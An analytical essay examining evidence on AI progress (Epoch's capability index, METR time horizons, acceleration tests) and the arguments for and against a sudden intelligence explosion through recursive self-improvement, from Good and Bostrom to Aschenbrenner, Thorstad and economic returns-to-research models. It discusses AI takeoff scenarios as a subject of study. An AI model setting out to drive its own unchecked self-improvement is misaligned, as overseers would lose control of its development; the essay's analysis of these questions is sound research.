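Epoch AI keeps old benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), even though current models have mastered them, so that the index extends further back in time.

The method estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models at the same time, using models that have taken overlapping sets of tests. For each benchmark, a logistic (S-shaped) curve relates ability to the expected score. Epoch AI writes the curve as follows for a mathematics index built on the same principle:

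probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The odds that a model answers a question correctly are e^(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The index resembles Elo because each extra point of ability multiplies these odds by a fixed factor, e^a. If a model gains the same number of points every year, its odds of answering a given question correctly are multiplied by the same factor each year.

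Epoch AI set the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory going from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as going from 100 to 110. But Epoch AI notes that other things we care about needn't increase linearly with the index. When the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

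Companies can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI runs some tests itself, but other scores come from developers, who may select the flattering ones. A specialised model can also score low despite being excellent in its field. This is reasonable for a general index, but it means the lopsided mathematician from the start of this report could make a breakthrough that barely changes the ECI.

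### How time horizons work

METR's time horizon has the advantage of measuring AI ability in a natural unit, human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human working time, and the 50% time horizon is the working time at which that chance is 50%.

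The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish much faster. A system's reliability also varies among tasks of that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

A simple calculation shows why horizons might grow exponentially. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and the system has the same small chance e of ruining the task at each one. It completes n steps with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls to 50% when n is about 0.69/e. That value of n is the system's horizon, which is about 69 steps with an error rate of 1% and about 690 with 0.1%. If the error rate halves every few months, the horizon therefore doubles every few months.

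Real systems don't fit this model well. It implies that the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon, but the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability and only one hour at 80%. So length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. GPT-5's results suggest that a system may also lack a skill the task requires, and then fail however short the task is.

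METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, so even an infinite time horizon would cover only tasks of that kind. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has written down. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Developers have recently made much of their progress by training AI with rewards for answers that a computer can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would bring the same success where no such check exists.

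METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons in other fields, including self-driving and general computer use. These horizons also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so a single figure is a poor measure of AI ability in general.

Todd notes that many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because a system that can plan and correct its errors for weeks should be able to do so for months. One of his readers disagrees, arguing that a junior programmer who handles projects of several weeks well can't automatically run one that lasts years. If the first view is right, the horizon could rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability. That would matter a great deal in practice, but it wouldn't show that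 AI research had sped up.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In its first study of time horizons, METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The horizon was doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

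Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful public test of whether such a change is real. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Two others allowed one change of pace, either at a point estimated from the data or by giving reasoning models a separate line. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. The remaining five curves accelerated continually. In order from the mildest, they were a straight line plus a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Since the time horizon was already in logarithms, a straight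 line in this test means that the horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that it grows double-exponentially.

A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly, as the doomsday formula for population did. The researchers therefore judged each curve on data it had not yet been fitted to. They fitted all the curves to the early models and measured how far off the predictions were for later models. Then they added one more observation and repeated the process. They decided in advance to rely mainly on the prediction errors for the following six months. To check that the results were stable, they prepared the data in four different ways and tested whether leaving out individual observations changed which curve predicted best.

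Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI accepts that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

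We would expect the winning pair of lines if a new method had raised the pace once, and a curve that kept bending upwards if AI systems were increasingly speeding up their own development. The result is therefore evidence against continual acceleration up to early 2026, but it is weak. Several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well on each individual measure, and the researchers already knew that reasoning models had arrived when they chose which curves to test. Other changes came at about the same time as reasoning models, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and more computing while a model answers. The test can't show which of these changes mattered most.

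### The public frontier in 2026

Epoch AI later fitted a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models released up to June 2026 and found that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. Training compute grew at roughly the same rate throughout, so the faster progress must have come largely from getting more ability out of the same amount of compute.

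| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Epoch AI's trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

GPT-6 Astra is the most informative entry because it came out after Epoch AI had fitted the line. Its score, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is within a point of the line's prediction. The frontier rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. At five points per doubling, the trend of 14 points a year would correspond to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

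*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budgets, but only until it took up a large share. The ECI had shown no slowdown by September 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

A modest acceleration could also have gone unnoticed. The 90% prediction interval for early September runs from 162 to 171, a range equal to more than seven months of progress at the current pace. A single score can also hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

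Time horizons can't settle the question for 2026, because METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Todd had estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for this model, but the longest task in the set takes about 30. Once a system can do most of the long tasks, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% depends on extrapolation, and one or two results can change it a lot.

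Even below that limit, the trend depends on which tasks are used. When METR replaced part of its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

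The public record also leaves out models that companies have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that AI ability jumped once and otherwise improved at the same pace, but he argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

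## The argument for a sudden takeoff

Measurements of AI models up to 2026 come from years when people still directed most AI research. The argument for a sudden takeoff is about what would happen if AI systems did that research themselves. Its authors word it differently, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems become as good as human experts at AI research.
2. More capable AI systems do better AI research.
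3. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round of improvement to the next.
4. Nothing outside the loop, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, sets the pace.
5. AI can rise far above the human level before it reaches a ceiling.
6. Therefore, the passage from human level to superintelligence is short.

Premises 1 and 2 imply recursive self-improvement, but the process could still fade out, go slowly or reach a limit just above the human level. Premises 3, 4 and 5 rule out those outcomes.

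### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

Good's 1965 paper describes the feedback loop behind this argument, in which a machine designs better machines, which then design even better ones. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason why the gains would continue or why the process would be quick.

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" argues that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine what a change would do, while natural selection has to try it on living animals. Vinge thought that machines would run such mental trials much faster still. This supports premise 4 wherever a simulation can replace a real trial, which is much easier for a board game than for a new kind of chip.

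The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make the argument rigorous in a 2010 paper. He relied on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

Even a slight shrinkage in the gains from each round of improvement can prevent an intelligence explosion. If every round raises intelligence by 10%, it grows a thousandfold in 73 rounds. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never exceeds about 2.65 times its starting level, however many rounds there are.

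The thesis also does not specify how long a round takes. Seventy-three rounds would take 73 days at one round a day, but more than 36 years at two rounds a year. Chalmers cautiously allowed decades for the steps beyond human level, so his argument supports an intelligence explosion but does not show that it would be sudden.

His evidence for the thesis was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He said that a fairly small difference in ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing worked when the easiest discoveries in computing were still available, so his success can't show that gains will hold up over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than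 Turing but much less able to design a computer. Both objections seem right, though the second is weaker against an argument that starts from skill at AI research instead of general intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the main uncertainty was whether an AI's gains from improving itself would last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms, which he called the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" (Yudkowsky, 2013).

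He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, after further radioactive decay, and without them k would have been below 1. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as these late neutrons appeared. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations in both cases, and only the generation time differs. A sudden takeoff needs both a k above 1, which corresponds to premise 3, and a short generation time, which corresponds to premise 4.

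Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", an AI that invests work w gains only log(w). With w = 1,000 and base-ten logarithms, the gain is 3. Reinvesting that gain raises the total only to log(1,003), or about 3.001, and further reinvestment hardly changes it. In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows exponentially, so growth speeds up gradually. He attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate about takeoff. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI can improve itself quickly by rewriting its software or getting more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

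His argument for the explosion comes partly from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect that if each step in intelligence were much harder than the last. He also points out that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

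The evolutionary evidence is weak, as Yudkowsky partly concedes when he calls his summary "incredibly oversimplified". How long evolution took to get from one species to the next depends on how strongly their surroundings rewarded intelligence, as well as on how hard the improvement was. If intelligence became more useful once early humans had tools and language, evolution could have kept up its pace even though each step was harder. The point about reinvestment is stronger because it rests on a real difference between AI and people, but it doesn't establish how large k would be.

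### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book covers all the premises. It describes the growth of machine intelligence with the formula

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of improvement takes. As Grace remarks in *Superintelligence 6*, the formula is true by definition. Any prediction has to come from assumptions about how the two quantities change.

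Bostrom expects optimization power to rise in two stages. As AI nears human level, it attracts more money and researchers. After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself and increases as the AI improves. If recalcitrance stays constant while effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential, but not necessarily fast.

In a box on kinetics, Bostrom works out a more dramatic case. He supposes that before the crossover a roughly constant human effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall as capacity rises, halving with each doubling. If this pattern continues and the system adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence I, the equation becomes

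dI/dt = a·I·(1 + I),

where I is 1 at the crossover and a is about 0.0385 per month. The 1 in the brackets represents the people outside and the I represents the system's own contribution. Apart from the constant, this is Moravec's equation for people and computers working together, and it reaches infinity. On Bostrom's figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

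The cases below show how much depends on the fall in recalcitrance. They differ only in that assumption, and have the same human effort and the same pace at the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion to intelligence | 7.5 months | 17.9 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| rises in proportion to intelligence | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

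The times to the first doubling differ by a factor of two, but the times to thousandfold growth differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Observers who saw an early burst of self-improvement could therefore infer rather little about how far it would go.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works through the case of rising recalcitrance and finds that growth becomes linear. Recalcitrance might rise because a system finds the easy improvements early and then has to search longer and longer for others. Benthall says that Bostrom doesn't consider this possibility. That is a little unfair because, although the box doesn't include this case, the book predicts diminishing returns for several other routes to higher intelligence, including drugs and brain emulations.

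Bostrom cites Moore's law and advances in software as evidence that recalcitrance falls. Thorstad replies that chipmakers' research effort grew enormously while they kept doubling capacity, and that doubling hardware capacity does not double intelligence. If it did, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the number of transistors on a leading chip grew from 3,500 to 114 billion. With both corrections, the hardware record suggests that recalcitrance rises, and Bostrom's own formula then gives no explosion.

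### Grace's verdict

Bostrom also gives reasons for low recalcitrance that do not depend on Moore's law. The last missing insight might arrive when everything else is already in place. A new human-level AI might quickly learn an enormous amount by reading the whole internet, or its owners might buy it much more hardware. Any of these could quickly bring the AI to the crossover.

In *Superintelligence 6*, her discussion of the chapter, Grace found this case for a faster over a slower takeoff "weak". She asked why developers would leave such easy gains untouched until AI had reached human level. A system that could benefit from reading the internet would probably have read most of it before then. Gains from extra text and hardware are also one-off, and a single insight rarely transforms a large field.

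Later events have supported her point about reading. Developers trained language models on much of the internet years before the models could do research at a human level, and they bought hardware as fast as they could. One such reserve remains, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When a model first becomes good enough to do research, its developer will already have the chips to run a great many copies.

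Grace also questioned how much the extra money and attention would achieve. She compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980 after the oil crisis, with measures of progress in those technologies. She found surprisingly little relationship, and some of the progress curves were almost straight throughout. This illustrates that a surge of effort doesn't automatically speed up progress, though one funding spike is limited evidence because research can take many years to affect prices and performance.

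Grace's main complaint was that the argument lacked numbers. A project's effort can grow a lot while the project still contributes less to its own progress than the rest of the world does. To show that a crossover was likely, Bostrom would have had to estimate how much effort would grow and how much growth the crossover required. Grace concluded that the chapter had not established its case for a fast takeoff, not that a fast takeoff was unlikely.

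### A decade of progress in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added numerical estimates to the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, argues that AI needs to automate only AI research to set off an intelligence explosion. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI as capable as an expert human researcher. AI research happens mostly on computers, so automating it does not depend on robots or laboratories being ready.

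He estimates that by about 2027 the leading companies' chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, assuming a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. A leading AI company had a few hundred researchers working on algorithms at the time, so the workforce would become several hundred thousand times larger, which he rounds to a million.

Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research labour to make research go only about ten times as fast, mainly because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. If speed rises as a power of the number of researchers, this implies an exponent of one-sixth, so each tenfold increase in researchers would raise the speed of research by only about 47%. That is a pessimistic view of extra labour, but it would still be too optimistic if some essential part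 of the work could not go faster at all.

At tenfold speed, a decade of algorithmic progress would take one year. He estimates the 2024 rate at half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, so algorithmic efficiency would grow 100,000-fold in that one year, doubling roughly every 22 days.

A 100,000-fold gain in that year would equal a little over four years of growth in effective compute at the recent rate. Aschenbrenner compares it to the four-year step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. A step of that size, starting from systems as good as expert researchers, might well lead to superintelligence, but nobody can infer that from the size of the gain alone.

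This version depends less on premise 3 than Bostrom's does. In Bostrom's box, the explosion comes from an infinite loop of improvements, whereas for Aschenbrenner the sudden arrival of so many researchers could produce a large one-off gain even if each further round brought a smaller one. His argument still requires the gains to last for five orders of magnitude, and he argues that they will because current methods are still crude.

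The argument needs a stronger version of premise 1. If AI does 90% of a researcher's work and people have to do the rest at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, and the millions of copies will spend most of their time waiting. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last parts of the job could be hard to automate and thinks they would delay the explosion by a couple of years. He sketches a gradual run-up in which AI first speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2, then 3, then 10. He considers an overnight explosion implausible and expects it to take about a year.

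### Room above the human level

This could lead to superintelligence only if human ability is well below the maximum, and the physical evidence suggests that it is. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and nerve signals travel no faster than about 120 metres a second. Processors run billions of cycles a second, and signals in an optical cable travel more than a million times as fast as in a nerve. An AI system doesn't think a million times as fast as a person, because it needs a huge number of operations for every word. But its owner can make each copy faster by running fewer of them. Situational Awareness estimates that a company could run a million automated researchers at about 100 times human speed, each doing a year's work in under four days.

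It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human researcher, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once a single AI system has learned the job, its developer can copy it as often as the hardware allows, and each copy can learn from what the others learn. Brains have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas a large data centre uses millions of times as much power. A language model can work with an entire codebase in its context window, while people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once.

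These advantages might amount only to a very large, very fast team of ordinary researchers. Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce a human insight. The main evidence that machines could think better, and not just more, comes from comparisons between brains. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans have language and science. Differences among human brains are much smaller, yet they separate an average student from Einstein.

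Some writers call the human range of intelligence narrow because people's brains differ little, while Aschenbrenner calls it very wide because their achievements differ greatly. Either way, small changes in a design can make a large difference to its ability. But engineers can't learn from this which changes to make, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain in which small changes mattered so much.

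People also learn from far less data than AI does. A child hears at most a few hundred million words while growing up, while developers train leading models on many trillions. Much better learning methods must therefore be physically possible, though AI researchers may or may not be able to find them within months.

### Chess and Go

Chess is one example of what has happened when machines reached human level. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played in tournaments at the level of an ordinary amateur. It took another thirty years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

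Go programs crossed the upper part of the range much faster. In 2013 the best still needed a head start of four stones to beat a top professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo won an even match against the European champion in October 2015, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked player in the world in 2017. Later that year, after three days of training, a version called AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee.

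Progress didn't stop at the level of the best humans in either game, so the human level doesn't seem to be a natural barrier. Machines took thirty years to cross the human range in chess, so they don't necessarily cross it quickly. Human engineers made the improvements in both games, so the results are evidence that there is room above the human level, but not evidence of self-improvement.

The room to improve on human performance also depends on the task. Noughts and crosses has none, since any attentive child can play it perfectly. Chess may well be a draw with perfect play, in which case even an ideal player could not beat a careful opponent every time. AI research surely has plenty of room, but unlike Go, it has no fixed rules that let a computer simulate millions of attempts in a day. Researchers have to train models to see whether an idea works.

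### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet denied that an isolated mind could keep making itself more intelligent. In a 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", he argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a particular kind of problem. He gave the examples that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and that a person who grows up without human contact doesn't learn to speak.

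Chollet added that most human ability lies outside individual brains, in books, tools and institutions. A modern scientist achieves more than a Stone Age hunter with much the same brain because civilisation has improved. On this view, improving an AI's brain would soon bring little benefit unless its surroundings improved too, and civilisation as a whole changes slowly. He also noted that people with very high IQs seldom have an exceptional impact on the world, which suggests to him that circumstances, rather than intelligence, usually limit what people achieve.

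His argument is strong against the idea that a machine could become superintelligent by thinking in isolation, but weaker against AI systems that already have access to human books, software and computers. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home doesn't learn physics, so the brain must matter a great deal once the surroundings are rich enough. Millions of cooperating AI systems could also develop tools and knowledge of their own.

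Chollet's argument is a better reason to doubt how fast an AI would improve than how intelligent it could become. If an AI needs new instruments, data or experiments to become more intelligent, it has to wait for them. Benthall reaches a similar conclusion from statistics. He lists four ways for a machine to predict better: more accurate calculation, faster calculation, better starting assumptions and better data. Accuracy can't improve once a calculation is perfect, hardware limits speed, and a machine can't choose better starting assumptions without evidence. Large gains therefore require hardware and data from outside the machine.

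Benthall shows that limits exist, but not that AI is close to them. Recent gains in algorithmic efficiency show that software alone has had plenty of room for improvement. But developers learn which methods work by running experiments, so the question is again how much a machine can learn without waiting for experimental results. Yudkowsky would add that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around whatever limits it.

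### Thorstad's case and the reply

Thorstad faults Chalmers and Bostrom, and also argues that anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion carries a heavy burden of proof. He is disputing the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Sustaining faster growth for long enough would be extraordinary, and he thinks the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence.

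He gives four further reasons for doubt. Ideas become harder to find, a single step that can't go faster can hold up the whole process, and physical resources run short. Exponential growth in computing has also brought only linear gains in performance, as he illustrates with chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasts and the search for oil.

The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of scale, as with Elo ratings and odds of winning, and intelligence has no agreed unit. People who predict a thousandfold increase in intelligence face the same difficulty, and Thorstad reasonably asks them to say what that increase would consist of.

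Thorstad's 2022 working paper said that the singularity hypothesis rested on "implausible" growth assumptions. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, softened the description of these assumptions to "undersupported". A lack of support is a reason not to be confident in a sudden takeoff, but it isn't evidence that one can't happen. AI researchers seem to take the possibility seriously without expecting it. In a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI.

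Tom Davidson and a co-author replied to such criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that the objections to it are much less convincing. They also offer evidence from machine learning that the strong growth assumptions are plausible.

The distinction is important because superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may require far less than the thousandfold increase that Thorstad uses as his threshold. If gains shrank after a year or two of very rapid progress, the explosion Thorstad describes would not have happened, but AI could already have reached superintelligence. His objections about ideas, bottlenecks and resources also apply to this shorter process, but with less force, because these obstacles would have less time to build up.

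Few participants in the dispute deny that better AI would do better research, and there is good evidence that abilities above the human level are possible. The main disagreements are about whether the gains shrink too fast (premise 3) and whether experiments, hardware or the remaining human work would limit the speed of progress (premise 4). Premise 1 also matters because AI that does most of a researcher's job may have only a small fraction of the effect of AI that does all of it.

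## Whether AI research runs into diminishing returns

Long before anyone applied the question to AI, economists studied how quickly the gains from research shrink. Paul Romer built a model in which the economy's growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Ritter (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that American data since the Second World War contradict this model. Research has expanded, yet productivity grows more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s.

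In 1995 the economist Charles Jones changed the model to allow for this. His equation is the one that Ord applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

The growth rate is δ·L^λ·A^(−β), where A is again the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. At 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Romer's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

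AI research has already used up some easy gains, since each discovery can be made only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

### When the software does the research

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C, their labour is L = C·A and the growth rate becomes

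δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β).

A higher A now speeds up research by supplying more labour (λ) and slows it down by leaving harder problems (β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, twice the effort makes the software four times as efficient, which is more than enough to double the effort again. If r is 0.5, twice the effort makes it only 1.4 times as efficient, and growth slows.

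Here r always means λ/β. It is above 1 exactly when the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β is above 1, but r and p are different numbers. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. Sources use the letter r for both, and because both have their threshold at 1, it is easy to mistake an estimate of one for an estimate of the other.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ = 1, each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

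| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow 32-fold | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years | just over 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2½ years | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5 years | 27 years |

An r of 1.2 is hard to tell from an r of 0.7 in the first year, but the difference is enormous over ten doublings. If λ is below 1, doubling times shrink or grow more gradually. With r = 2, for example, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last if λ = 0.5, compared with 0.71 times if λ = 1.

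In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives an informal reason to expect a low λ. He thinks a company will see more repetition and loss as it puts more AI agents on a problem. Copies of one model may well have the same ideas and make the same mistakes more often than the human researchers the data come from. On the other hand, a company can coordinate its copies, while rival laboratories often duplicate each other's work in secret. If λ were lower for AI than for people, r would be lower too.

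### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists. They calculated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s.

The same figures imply a high r, which makes an intelligence explosion more plausible. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort doubled only a little over four times. Chip research got harder, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. If the chips had supplied research labour in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated strongly.

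For the US economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply an r of only about a third. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, which seems to be true nearly everywhere. A skeptic about the intelligence explosion has to make the much stronger claim that β is larger than λ in AI research.

The economy-wide figure may also have causes that would not apply to AI. Ritter reports that the White House's science office seems to blame institutional problems at funding agencies and universities, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. To the extent that institutional problems are the cause, estimates of β from historical data are too high for AI systems doing research, which would not have to apply for grants.

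### Estimates for software

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth tried to estimate r for AI itself. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected evidence on how fast software improves in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and compared it with growth in the number of human researchers. If efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, r is simply one growth rate divided by the other:

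r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

They found that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, so r is probably above 1. They conclude that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, producing far more advanced systems within months without new chips or factories.

In a second paper that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden asked how fast and how large such an explosion would be. They ran many simulations, using a central estimate of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60% that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. Both percentages depend heavily on their judgement about inputs nobody has measured, such as how much faster research would go at the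 moment of full automation.

That initial speed-up can make progress very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles every seven and a half months, and full automation suddenly makes research eight times as fast. The next doubling then takes about four weeks. With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, each later doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The first year still brings nearly six doublings, which would have taken about three and a half years at the old pace. The second year brings only two more. By the third, progress is slower than before automation, when the number of researchers was still growing.

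Diminishing returns this strong would therefore matter much more if superintelligence were ten or fifteen years of progress beyond human level than if it were three or four.

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers disagree about both growth rates in the formula for r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a modern AI system. It also cites estimates that staff at the leading companies grows two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The table shows r for each combination.

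| Efficiency growth per year | r if research effort doubles every year | r if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (training, an earlier estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods together) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all methods together) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The column for doubling applies if we count only researchers and use the low estimate of how fast their numbers have grown. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and computing power has grown faster than staff. If we include it in research effort, the column for tripling is more accurate, and r drops by more than a third.

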